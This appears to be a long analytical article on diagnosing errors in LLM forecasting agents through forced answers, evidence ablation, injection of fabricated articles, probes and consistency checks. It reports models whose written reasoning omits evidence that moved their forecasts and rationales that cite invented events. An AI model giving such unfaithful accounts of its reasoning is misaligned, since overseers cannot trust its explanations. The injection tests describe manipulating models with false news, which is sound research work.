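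Settling early can also be a sensible use of effort, though it is a problem when the first answer is wrong. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with good reason to be confident gains little by working the answer out again, and may do better to trust its first answer than to follow a mistake in its own reasoning.

An analyst who sees only the rationale is normally reading text written, to some degree, after the fact. Models that reason before answering have usually reached a number, or something close to it, before they begin explaining it to the reader. People also write up decisions after making them, and their accounts can be honest or dishonest.

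### Forecasting agents choose their own evidence

The Eternis forecaster received its evidence in the prompt, but an agent has to search for evidence, and its reasoning between searches determines what it looks for. Even if the final paragraphs of that reasoning don't change the forecast, earlier ones may have affected it by influencing which pages the agent read.

The forecast of the Nigerian university strike shows how much a forecast can change before the agent gives its final answer. If the Opus 4.6 agent had been forced to answer while it still thought the warning strike met the criteria, it would probably have given a probability close to 100%, but its final forecast was 72%.

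A forced-answer test for agents would need to stop the agent after each search and require a probability. If the probability after the last page matched the final forecast, the closing analysis probably contributed little. Murphy's forecasting system does something similar, but its model rewrites its evidence summary along with each new probability, so the record shows when the forecast changed but not whether the writing changed it.

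None of the studies described here ran this test on an agent or a leading commercial model. The largest model they tested was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and they tested it only on exam questions. Providers could run the full test on their own commercial models, but outsiders would struggle to, because they can't cut off reasoning that the provider hides.

Early beliefs might matter more for agents that search for articles than for models that are given them. An agent that expects a strike may search for threats and past strikes, and the pages it finds will then support its expectation. The agent's forecast would follow from its evidence, but its first guess would have helped to select that evidence. This is speculation based on Wan and colleagues' results with small models, and a search log alone couldn't confirm it.

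### Error categories that blame a step in the reasoning

Many error categories attribute the error to a step partway through an argument, such as dismissing a warning sign or retreating to a cautious number. If the model settled on its forecast before the argument began, that step can't have introduced the error and was at most a missed opportunity to correct it.

By the Eternis figures, this would apply to most wrong answers. After reasoning, the model kept 72% of its wrong forced answers and corrected 4%, so it had reached roughly three-quarters of its wrong final answers before it wrote any reasoning. Not all of these were errors of judgment, because the best available guess on an open-ended question is often wrong. Still, an analyst who picked out the weakest step in the reasoning behind them would usually have chosen one that didn't cause the wrong answer.

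The test could settle cases like the turnout forecast. Schwarz argues that the agent calculated a turnout above the threshold, then became too cautious and answered 25%. Researchers could force the agent to answer just before the calculation and again just after it. If both answers were near 25%, the calculation never influenced the forecast, so the agent didn't retreat from it, and the question would be why the agent ignored its own arithmetic. If the forced answer rose to 55% after the calculation but the final forecast was 25%, the agent did retreat, and "too cautious" would be a fair label.

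An early-settled forecast is less of a problem for labels that concern the evidence. If a prompt lacks a decisive fact, both the forced answer and the reasoned answer get worse, so "missing context" can be the right diagnosis no matter how early the forecast settled.

A label about how a model read its evidence could describe an error made before or during the written reasoning. The agent may have taken the union leader's threat too literally while processing the page, before writing about it. The label "took the threat at face value" would then be correct, but the sentence an analyst would quote from the rationale would only be a report of the mistake. Deleting or correcting that sentence wouldn't have changed the forecast.

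## What happens to the forecast and the rationale when the evidence is changed?

A forced answer shows whether a model needed its written reasoning, but not which piece of evidence the forecast depended on. Researchers can investigate that by making a controlled change to the evidence, called a *perturbation*, and rerunning the forecast. An *ablation* removes a piece of evidence, and an *injection* adds one, often a false one.

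Changing the evidence also tests faithfulness. If removing an article changes the forecast, the article influenced it, and a faithful account of the reasoning should reflect that. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, researchers from Goodfire and Eternis ran both kinds of test on Eternis's 8-billion-parameter forecaster. They examined its reasoning traces, and a shorter rationale written for a reader might leave out more.

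### Removing one article at a time

The researchers used 354 questions whose prompts included at least one news article. They removed each article in turn, which gave 1,303 shortened prompts, and ran every prompt three times, including the originals. For each removal, they measured how much the forecast and the reasoning changed.

The forecast change is the difference between the average probability with all the articles and the average without the one they removed.

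To measure the reasoning change, the researchers scored how similar two traces are by the words they share and the order of their characters. Traces from the same prompt already differ, so the researchers took the average similarity among the three original traces and subtracted the average similarity between the original and new traces. If the originals score 0.40 against one another and 0.35 against the new traces, the reasoning change is 0.05. A result of zero or less means the text changed no more than it would have if the original prompt had been run again.

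Changes in the forecast were only weakly correlated in size with changes in the reasoning (0.215). Of the 460 article removals that moved the forecast by more than 5 points, 107 (23%) produced no measured change in the reasoning, which the researchers call "stealth influence".

That description assumes that the missing article caused each shift of more than 5 points.

### How often chance moves a forecast by 5 points

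Because of run-to-run variation, two averages will differ even if nothing in the prompt has changed. With *s* for the standard deviation of single forecasts, and *n₁* and *n₂* for the number of runs in each average, the typical size of that difference is:

standard error of the difference = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Liptay and colleagues ran a different model, the Opus 4.6 agent, eight times on difficult questions and found that *s*, the standard deviation of its forecasts, averaged 8 points. The difference between two three-run averages would then have a standard error of 8 × √(2/3), or 6.5 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the two averages will differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time by chance.

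That figure is probably too high for the Eternis forecaster, which read the same articles in every run. Liptay's team chose questions partly because an earlier model's forecasts varied a lot on them, and their agent searched for new evidence each time. The table shows the effect of smaller standard deviations, assuming no removal had any real effect.

| Standard deviation of single forecasts | Chance of a shift above 5 points | Expected number in 1,303 removals |
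|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4% | 50 |
| 4 points | 13% | 160 |
| 5 points | 22% | 290 |
| 6 points | 31% | 400 |
| 8 points | 44% | 580 |

The researchers observed 460 such shifts. Real effects would add to the shifts caused by chance, so if every question had the same standard deviation, it could not be much above 6.5 points. If some questions varied far more than others, the average standard deviation could be higher.

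The researchers have published how often this model's runs agree on an answer, but not how much its stated probability varies. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) offers the nearest substitute, a test of a forecasting system built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. Between two sets of runs on unchanged questions, the forecasts differed by 6 points on average, and 12% moved from one side of 50% to the other. Each forecast was the median of five runs, which should have reduced the variation. But the system wrote its own search queries, so it may not have read the same articles both times.

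Chance could account for many of the 107 silent removals. If an article has no effect on the forecast or the reasoning, the measured reasoning change will fall above zero about half the time and below it otherwise. So if 214 of the 460 shifts had happened by chance, about 107 of them would look silent, even if the reasoning reflected every real influence. A standard deviation of 4 to 5 points would be enough to produce that many chance shifts.

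By the same arithmetic, the 23% could also be too low. When removing an article changes the forecast but not the reasoning, the reasoning measure is still above zero about half the time. The 107 removals could therefore be only about half of those that changed the forecast and left the reasoning the same. So the 23% is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The result is harder to interpret because all the removals for one question share the same three original runs. If those runs happened to give high probabilities, every article would appear to have supported the forecast. Random variation also pulls the correlation toward zero. If half the variance in each measure were noise, a true correlation of about 0.43 would appear as 0.215.

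The researchers predicted that the shifts would stand out from ordinary variation, but they report no test of this. They corrected for run-to-run variation in the text and used a fixed 5-point threshold for the probability.

### Unchanged words and changed answers

The similarity score compares wording, not meaning. A trace that changes "the minister confirmed the visit" to "the minister denied the visit" scores as similar because almost all its words stay the same, while a trace that makes the same argument in new sentences scores as different. The researchers also recorded whether each trace cited the removed article by name or title, which is closer to what an analyst wants to know, but the 23% figure doesn't use that measure.

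Comparing probabilities alone can miss a change in the forecast, because each probability belongs to whichever answer the model gave. Suppose a model, given five articles, predicts with 70% confidence that a court hearing will take place in Westminster. Without one of the articles, it predicts Manchester, also with 70% confidence. The answer has changed, but the measured change in probability is zero.

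Averages can be misleading for the same reason. If three runs give Westminster at 80%, Manchester at 40% and Westminster at 75%, their average of 65% isn't the probability of any one outcome. Runs often disagreed in this way, with an average of 1.86 different answers per question over ten runs at the lowest randomness setting and 3.50 at the highest. A yes-or-no question avoids the problem because the probability always refers to the same event.

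Removing one article at a time can also miss influential evidence. If two articles report that a minister has resigned, the model can still learn about the resignation from one when the other is removed. Neither removal would change the forecast much, although the resignation might be the main reason for it.

### Adding a false article

For the injection test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. They added it to the prompt and ran the forecaster three times. A Claude Sonnet model then judged whether each trace cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected it.

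| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast adopts the false evidence | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resists it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model adopted the false evidence on more than four-fifths of the questions, and its reasoning nearly always mentioned the article. It adopted the evidence without mentioning the article on only 12 questions. The researchers conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence but is open about doing so.

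They counted a question as mentioning the article if any of its three traces did. Even under the stricter method of counting each trace separately, only 46 of 1,227 traces (3.8%) adopted the article without mentioning it.

It is tempting to compare the 12 silent cases with the 107 silent removals. As a share of the questions on which the model adopted the false article, the 12 come to 2.9%, against 23% for the removals. But the two rates measure different things:

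- The 23% is a share of removals, and one question can contribute several. The 2.9% is a share of questions.
- After a removal, "silent" means that the new traces are about as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. After an injection, it means that a judge found no mention of one particular article.
- Claude wrote each false article to bear directly on the question, so it was hard to overlook. Many of the real articles may have mattered only a little.
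- A shift of just over 5 points after a removal could easily be chance.

So the results don't show that the model's reasoning mentions influential false evidence more often than influential true evidence. For a fairer comparison, researchers could check whether the original traces mentioned each article whose removal changed the forecast. Both tests would then measure how often the reasoning mentions an influential article.

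The injection result helps an analyst who finds a false report in a trace, because this model seldom adopted false evidence without mentioning it. But a mention doesn't prove that the article influenced the forecast. On 14.7% of the questions, the model mentioned the article in its reasoning but did not adopt the article's claim in its forecast.

### A stated reason the forecast may not have needed

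Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, also ran injection tests, on much stronger models. They gave several models questions about share prices, each with five news passages. They put a false article first among the passages and compared the resulting forecast with one made without it. They classified each forecast as a rise, a fall or a move too small to act on.

A model judge then read the rationales of three models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. It found that 95% gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6% questioned whether the event had happened. The false article changed the classification of only 60% of the forecasts, so in at least 35% of cases the rationale gave the invented event as the reason even though the model had reached the same classification without it.

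Suppose a model reads a false report of a large contract, predicts that the company's shares will rise and cites the contract, but would have predicted a rise without the report. If the shares fall, an analyst who reads the rationale will probably blame the false report. The report may have made the predicted rise larger, but it did not cause the model to get the direction wrong.

Zhang and Stadie also included controls that the Eternis study lacks. When the original forecast went against the false article, adding the article reversed the forecast 82% of the time, while rerunning the original prompt reversed it 17% of the time. On yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, the false article reversed 74% of opposing forecasts, compared with 5% when a system's own search had failed to find the article. These gaps are far too large for run-to-run variation to explain.

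In another control, they replaced the false article with a genuine one that the system hadn't retrieved. The genuine article changed 22% of the share-price decisions, compared with 64% for the false one. The researchers attribute the difference to the invented claim. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that models give more weight to false news than to true news, because only the false article was written for the question. Most of the 22% may be chance, since rerunning a similar system without any new article changed 18% of its decisions.

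In a second experiment, Zhang and Stadie gave the models two false articles that pointed in opposite directions, to test whether forecasts are more cautious when the rationale recognises conflicting evidence. The judge found that 83% of the rationales mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged about the direction. Forecasts were decisive as often when the rationale mentioned the conflict as when it didn't. An analyst who reads "the reports conflict" in a rationale therefore can't assume that the conflict lowered the model's confidence. The judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the forecasting models, although a researcher spot-checked its labels.

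### How much weight should a rumour get?

"Overweights rumours" is a common diagnosis, and an experiment can test part of it by changing only the source of a claim. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, did this with everyday situations. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas make it likely that it has rained, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival makes that less likely. Jhang introduced such new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked for the probability before and after adding it.

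New facts moved the probability in the expected direction in all 15 model configurations, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 16 to 29 points on average. Thirteen of them discounted hearsay, which moved the probability 2 to 9 points less than a fact the model had "learned". In some configurations, hearsay also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often, so the models weren't simply giving the evidence less weight.

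Jhang makes no claim about how large the change should have been, so it doesn't show whether the discount was large enough. People had labelled each fact as making the conclusion more or less likely, but not by how much. An analyst who says that a model overweighted a rumour needs a standard for how much the rumour should have changed the forecast.

Lu and Zhang tested another clue to reliability, the publisher's name. They gave their system the same false articles labelled as coming from major wire services, from obscure websites or from the outlets that appeared most often in their collection. The forecasts moved by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 points, so the label made almost no difference. They conclude that the model ignores the source. But the system condenses articles into bullet points before forecasting, and the publisher's name may have been dropped at that step.

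They also found that articles can move a forecast without supporting either side. Five balanced articles about the topic raised the average forecast by 3.6 points. On the original questions, the system's average forecast was 33% without articles and 49% with the ones it retrieved, although only 15% of the events happened. This complicates diagnoses like those of Karkar and Chopra, who compared forecasts with and without news, because some of the rise after a model reads a rumour may come from reading any relevant article. The test with balanced articles used a small model, and larger models may not show the same effect.

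One possible way to judge the size of a model's update is to compare it with the update human forecasters make. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) matched questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news items to make 1,613 pairs. They had six small models forecast each question with and without the news item, then compared the difference with the change in Metaculus's community forecast.

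They conclude that the models respond too little to news. This may still be consistent with the injection results, because a news item matched to a question by software will often matter less than an article written to sway the forecast. The evidence for the conclusion is indirect. Jhang points out that the main results measure errors and agreement on direction, but don't compare the size of the models' changes with the size of the humans'. The models gave their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of 3 percentage points.

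The researchers also asked the models directly whether each item should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone. The best model's answers matched the human judgment 49% of the time. When the researchers instead worked out the direction from its two forecasts, the match was 34%, about the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. The researchers note that part of the gap comes from subtracting one noisy probability from another. Still, a model can describe what news implies more accurately than its forecast reflects it. A sensible reading of the news in a rationale is therefore weak evidence that the forecast used the news that way.

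### What a probe adds

The Eternis study also used probes, which read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and so don't depend on the written reasoning. To build one, the researchers ran the forecaster once on each training question and had another model mark the answers right or wrong. Without changing the forecaster, they then trained the probe to estimate from the activations how likely an answer was to be right.

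The probe's estimates were better calibrated than the probabilities the forecaster stated. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups forecasts by probability, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share that proved right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. It was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the forecaster stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time.

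The probe was better than the stated confidence only at putting its estimates on the right scale, not at telling right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, each method gives the right one the higher number about 76% of the time. Adjusting the stated probabilities, for example by reading 93% as 70%, could also correct their scale. When the researchers compared a probe with adjusted confidence on mathematics problems, the adjusted confidence had the lower error for a model trained to state its confidence well, 0.125 against 0.143. They report no such comparison for forecasts.

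They then studied the perturbations with a second probe, which had a different design and read a different layer of the model. For each removed or injected article, they compared the change in the probe's estimate with the change in the stated probability. Across all 1,792 cases, the two changes had a correlation of 0.565 and went in the same direction 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% of the time in the 107 silent removals.

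The researchers call this probe a lie detector because it registers changes that the reasoning leaves out. They contrast its correlation of 0.565 with the 0.215 for changes in the reasoning, but the 0.215 covers only removals, while the 0.565 also includes injections. Injected articles probably caused large shifts in both the probe and the forecast, which would raise the correlation even if the two agreed poorly on small shifts.

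The probe also can't show whether the missing article caused the forecast to change in the silent removals. The probe and the model's stated probability both estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right, so both should fall if a run happens to produce a less certain answer, even if the missing article had nothing to do with it. The probe helps to confirm that the model's confidence changed, which the stated probability already showed.

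For the same reason, a probe can't show why a forecast moved. A 10-point fall in its estimate looks the same whether the model lost a key fact, detected a contradiction or switched to another answer. To connect the fall to an article, researchers still have to remove that article and compare the new result with a rerun of the original prompt.

Probing also requires access to the model's *weights*, its learned parameters, because someone has to run the model and record its activations. This limits the method to downloadable models, unless a provider does the probing itself. Each model also needs its own probe. For two other downloadable models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers trained each probe on 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes.

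### Comparing search with judgment

A bad forecast can come from poor research or from a poor reading of good research. Liptay and colleagues compared the two without reading any rationales. Four models forecast the BTF-2 questions twice, first as agents that did their own research, then from summaries of research the team had gathered earlier, without searching further. The table gives their Brier scores.

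| Model | Own research | Fixed research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the most accurate when it did its own searches, but Gemini beat it when both worked from the same summaries. This suggests that Opus's lead came from its research rather than better judgment of the evidence.

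Changing the evidence can have two effects that nearly cancel out in the overall score, so the score alone can make the change seem unimportant. GPT-5.4 scored slightly worse with the fixed research, although it was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The part of the Brier score that measures this ability, where higher is better, rose from 0.057 to 0.068, but the calibration penalty also rose, from 0.010 to 0.026. The summaries apparently gave the model more useful information than its own searches had, but its probabilities were less well calibrated.

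The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. The fixed summaries came from the live web, while the agents searched a stored collection of pages. Searching also involves some judgment, since an agent can follow up a doubt with another search. The prompt affected the results too. More detailed forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the fixed research from 0.141 to 0.129, while similar advice left the Opus agent's score unchanged at 0.131.

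A stricter version would have Gemini forecast from the pages Opus found, and Opus from the pages Gemini found. If both models did better with Opus's pages, that would be strong evidence that Opus was better at research. Liptay and colleagues don't report such a swap.

The published scores average results from more than a thousand questions, so they can't explain any single miss. But they cover good forecasts as well as bad ones, and nobody had to judge a rationale after learning the outcome. For the Nigerian strike, an exchange would mean giving another model the seven pages that the Opus agent opened. If that model also answered about 72%, the high forecast more likely came from the pages than from how Opus read them. An answer of about 30% over repeated runs would suggest the opposite.

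## How can a suspected cause of error be tested?

An analyst can test a suspected cause by changing it, keeping the rest of the evidence the same, and rerunning the forecast. The missed forecast of Brazil's circular economy bill is a good case for this test because the obvious explanation for the error already looks incomplete.

### The bill and the climate summit

Liptay and colleagues print the evidence the agent found. Leaders of Brazil's lower house had repeatedly put the bill on the agenda in 2025, but by 15 October, when the question opened, every session had closed before members reached the bill. Industry groups called the text a "legislative monster". In the bill's favour, the finance minister had named it a priority. In September the government, the opposition and business groups had also agreed to detach it from an older bill so that it could go to a vote, but the house had not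 yet done so.

The Opus 4.6 agent weighed these facts and gave a 30% chance, without searching for COP30, the climate summit. The better system treated the summit as a strong reason for the government to get the bill passed, and gave 70%. The house approved the bill on 29 October.

Liptay and colleagues classify the error as a failure to understand leaders' incentives. They point out that the agent never considered why the government would want a long-stalled bill passed just then. A reader will probably conclude that the agent would have forecast about 70% if it had found information about the summit.

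But the agent did find the summit in its other run, and it gave 35%. That is a small step in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, a scale on which equal steps correspond to equally strong evidence. In log-odds, 30% is −0.85, 35% is −0.62 and 70% is 0.85, so the run that found the summit closed 0.23 of a gap of 1.69, or about a seventh.

Even that seventh may be due to chance. If single forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points, as the Opus agent's did on difficult questions, two runs of the same prompt will differ by at least 5 points about two-thirds of the time.

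So the missing search is at best a partial explanation. Liptay and colleagues say that the second run heavily discounted the summit and relied on the bill's record of delays, but this diagnosis also comes from the agent's own text.

### Testing the diagnosis

The following procedure would test whether the missing link to the summit lowered the forecast.

1. Turn the error category into a prediction. "The agent missed the leaders' incentives" could fit almost any forecast. A testable version is "If the agent's pages had linked the bill to the summit, it would have given at least 55%." The rival prediction is that the agent would have read about the link and stayed near 30%. The analyst writes both down before running anything.
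2. Freeze the evidence. In the run that gave 30%, the agent opened five different pages: the official records of the two bills and three news articles. The analyst gives the model those pages and the search results it saw, and switches off its search tool. Without any edit, the model should still answer about 30%. If it answers 50%, the frozen version hasn't reproduced the error.
3. Make one minimal edit. The analyst adds a sentence to the article about the September agreement: "Environmental legislators have asked the house to approve the bill before Brazil hosts COP30 in November." This paraphrases a real request by a group of legislators, and the analyst would have to confirm that it was public by 15 October. The sentence doesn't say that approval is likely, because a model could simply copy that prediction.
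4. Make a *placebo edit*, a change of the same length that shouldn't matter. In the same place, the analyst adds "Legislators from several parties spoke to reporters about the bill after a long meeting on Wednesday." Extra text on a topic can raise a forecast even when it supports neither side, as Lu and Zhang found with balanced articles.
5. Run all three versions many times. The comparison should use new runs of the original pages, not the published 30%. That forecast entered the audit because it scored badly, and a forecast chosen for its bad score will tend to improve a little on a rerun with no change to the evidence.
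6. Subtract the average log-odds of the placebo version from that of the edited version.

The last step uses log-odds because a difference in percentage points can mislead. Moving from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.2, while moving from 2% to 7% multiplies them by 3.7. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst needs a rule for these cases, such as treating 100% as 99%.

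Suppose the placebo version averages 31%. If the edited version averages 60%, the missing link mattered a great deal. If it averages 34%, the agent gives the summit little weight even when an article states the link, and better searches wouldn't have helped much. Neither result would show that the edited version's forecast was right.

### How many runs

With *n* runs of each version, the standard error used for the article-removal experiments becomes s × √(2/n), where *s* is the standard deviation of single forecasts.

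By convention, researchers treat a difference as real when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, though, half of all experiments would fall short of that line. For an 80% chance of clearing it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. With *d* for the true difference:

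d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n), so n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

To detect a difference of 5 points when single forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points, the analyst needs 15.7 × (8/5)², or about 40, runs of each version. The same calculation in log-odds gives about 44 runs for a change from 30% to 35%.

Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect. A 10-point difference takes about 10 runs of each version, and a 20-point difference takes three or four, although the formula is rough for so few runs. An analyst can therefore quickly check the claim that finding the summit would have lifted the forecast to 70%, but checking the claim that missing it explains a seventh of the gap takes much longer.

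The Opus agent cost about $0.55 a question, including searches, so 40 runs of each of the three versions would cost at most $66. Repeating this for all 24 serious errors the experts found would cost about $1,600. Forecasts from frozen pages should cost less. They may also vary by less than 8 points, so ten trial runs of the original version would help in choosing *n*.

An analyst who tries many edits can also find a false cause by chance. If ten edits have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% significance level.

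### Edits that give misleading results

Deleting a fact is harder than adding one, because other pages may repeat it, sometimes indirectly, as in "the November conference in Belém". The model may also know the fact from training. Brazil's role as host of COP30 had been public since 2023, and Opus 4.6 had almost certainly read about it in training, so it would still know about the summit after an analyst deleted every mention of it. For this reason, the sentence added in the test links the bill to the summit instead of only announcing the summit.

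An edit can also make a page look strange. If the analyst deletes the paragraph about the September agreement but leaves "under this deal" in the next one, the model may lower its forecast because the page no longer makes sense. To check for this, the analyst can show people both versions and ask which one was edited. If they do no better than guessing, the edit probably reads naturally.

Freezing the pages leaves out any further searching an agent would do. An agent that reads about the summit might then search for the government's plans and find more reasons to expect a vote. With the search tool on, the edit would affect the forecast both directly and through the new pages. An analyst who wants to know whether the agent's research or its judgment failed can separate these effects by running the test with and without search. If the forecast rises only when the agent can search, the summit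 mattered mainly because it would have led the agent to other evidence.

### Claimed weights and fitted weights

This way of testing explanations has a precedent in research on human judgment. In a typical design, a judge makes many predictions from the same few *cues*, such as predicting students' grades from a test score and a school report. The researcher then finds the formula that best reproduces the predictions:

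prediction = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂ + constant

The *fitted weights*, w₁ and w₂, measure how much each cue affected the judge's answer. The researcher can compare them with the *claimed weights*, which come from asking the judge how much each cue counted.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this field in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (1971). By then the field had several hundred studies. The regression approach relates judgments to cues statistically, and the Bayesian approach starts from Bayes' rule. In *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task*, Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic describe both models as standards of ideal performance for human predictions.

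In two studies, forecasters' explanations were a poor guide to what they did. In an experiment reported in *Ingredients of intuitive regression*, people learned to predict a number from a single cue whose true usefulness the researchers controlled. The weights inferred from their predictions were more accurate than the weights they stated, so they used the cue better than they could describe. Yuan and colleagues found the reverse with small language models, which described the direction of a news item's effect better than their forecasts reflected it.

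Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested people's explanations with something close to an ablation. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. One group read the whole extract, and the others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without both. Neither passage had a detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, and average ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the emotional impact.

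Students who hadn't read the passages guessed what effect the passages would have had, and their guesses closely matched the mistaken reports of students who had read them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions by drawing on general ideas about what usually causes them, not by observing their own thinking. An analyst who finds the summit a convincing explanation may be relying on the same sort of general idea.

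The researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, but they admit that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Other psychologists later criticised the statistics in several studies by Nisbett and his colleagues, and a reanalysis of one found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. So the results show that a plausible explanation needs checking, not that explanations are always wrong.

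Models are easier to test this way than people. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups of students because someone who has read the crib passage can't then respond as if they hadn't. An analyst can give the same model each version of the evidence in a separate session, where it has no memory of the others.

### Varying two cues at once

Changing one cue at a time can miss causes that have an effect only in combination. The following invented experiment on the Brazilian bill varies both the link to the summit and the record of postponed votes. Each figure is the average of many forecasts.

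| | Record of postponed votes included | Record removed |
|---|---|---|
| No link to the summit | 30% | 42% |
| Link to the summit added | 34% | 68% |

With the record in place, adding the link raises the forecast by only 0.18 in log-odds, so an analyst who tested the summit alone would conclude that it hardly matters. Without the record, adding the link raises the forecast by 1.08. Removing the record and adding the link together raises it by 1.60, more than twice the sum of their separate effects (0.71). In this example, the agent responds strongly to the summit only when there is no history of delay to set against it.

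Birnbaum (1976) found something similar in people who predicted numbers from cues. A cue had less effect when more cues were available or when the other cue was more reliable. We would expect this from someone who takes a weighted average, because each new cue dilutes the rest. A cue's weight therefore depends on the other evidence.

The same table can be used to test the agent's stated reasons. Suppose that when both cues are present, the agent reports that the summit counted for 60% of its judgment and the delays for 40%. Removing only the summit from that version lowers the forecast by 0.18, while removing only the record of delays raises it by 1.42. The delays had about eight times the effect of the summit, so the reported weights are badly wrong.

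Measuring how two cues combine requires comparing four averages instead of two, so detecting a combined effect takes twice as many runs of each version as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

### Asking related questions

Some tests need neither a rationale nor an outcome. Probabilities have to obey certain rules, so researchers can ask a model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The table shows four of them, applied to the Brazilian bill.

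| Check | Rule | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Both answers should be equal | Will the house approve the bill? Will the bill win the house's approval? |
| Negation | The answers should add up to 100% | Will the house approve the bill? Will it fail to? |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | A: the house detaches the bill from the older one. B: the house approves the bill. |
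| Expected evidence | P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | The same two events |

Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that the house will detach the bill, a 55% chance of approval if it does, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. These imply a 39% chance of approval (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.15). If the agent's direct answer is 30%, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong, whatever the house does. The check doesn't identify which one, but the analyst can run it without reading the agent's argument.

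To score a violation, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets against the forecaster, using its probabilities as prices. If the probabilities contradict each other, the trader can make a profit whatever happens, and the score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For a forecast *p* and a forecast *q* of the opposite event:

guaranteed profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

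The score is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. For 89% and 1% the total is also off by 10 points, but the score is about 0.06, because errors near 0% or 100% raise the score more.

The researchers used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all resolved in mid-2024. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and another model call checked their logic. For each check, the researchers gave most of their forecasters 500 sets of questions. The forecasters used eight models from 2024, with and without written reasoning.

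OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets from forecasting sites and the paraphrase check on 56%. Some of these failures are probably due to run-to-run variation. If single forecasts near 50% had a standard deviation of 8 points, the forecasts for a question and its negation would add up to at least 10 points more or less than 100% in 38% of cases. Asking exactly the same question twice would provide a useful baseline for this variation.

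Inconsistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate, though this varied by check and question set. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to score slightly better. With only a dozen or so forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance. Paleka and colleagues also note that stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce some correlation even if consistency did not improve accuracy.

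### Asking what the model remembers

A model may base a forecast on a mistaken memory that its rationale never mentions. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tried to detect such errors by asking four models for the outcomes of 1,300 Polymarket questions that had closed in 2023 or 2024, along with supporting facts. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

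A wrong outcome scored 0, a right outcome with factual mistakes 0.5, and a right outcome with accurate facts 1. The researchers' example of a partly accurate memory was a model that correctly recalled Anna Sawai's Emmy for best drama actress but dated the ceremony a week late.

For each question to be forecast, the researchers found the ten past questions with the most similar wording and averaged the model's memory scores on them. When they compared models on the same question, a rise in this average from 0 to 1 was associated with a squared error 0.065 lower. Mistaken memories seemed to do more harm than gaps. Replacing a partly accurate memory among the ten with a wrong one was associated with an error about 0.02 higher, compared with 0.007 higher when the model didn't remember the question.

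The main result may mostly show that a model that accurately recalls some events also accurately recalls similar ones, and it probably isn't about forecasting. According to the paper's appendix, the squared errors come from resolved questions, and the number of forecasts, 4,897, equals the number of scorable answers in the memory test. Those questions had closed by the start of 2025, so the models' training data may have included many of the outcomes.

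Bhaskara and colleagues also collected 1,350 questions that were still open. These had no outcomes yet, so the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the market price. Better memory was associated with a smaller squared distance, but the association wasn't significant when they measured disagreement with log loss instead. Also, a model that disagrees with the market may be right. The published analysis lists 1,897 separate questions, more than the researchers say they collected.

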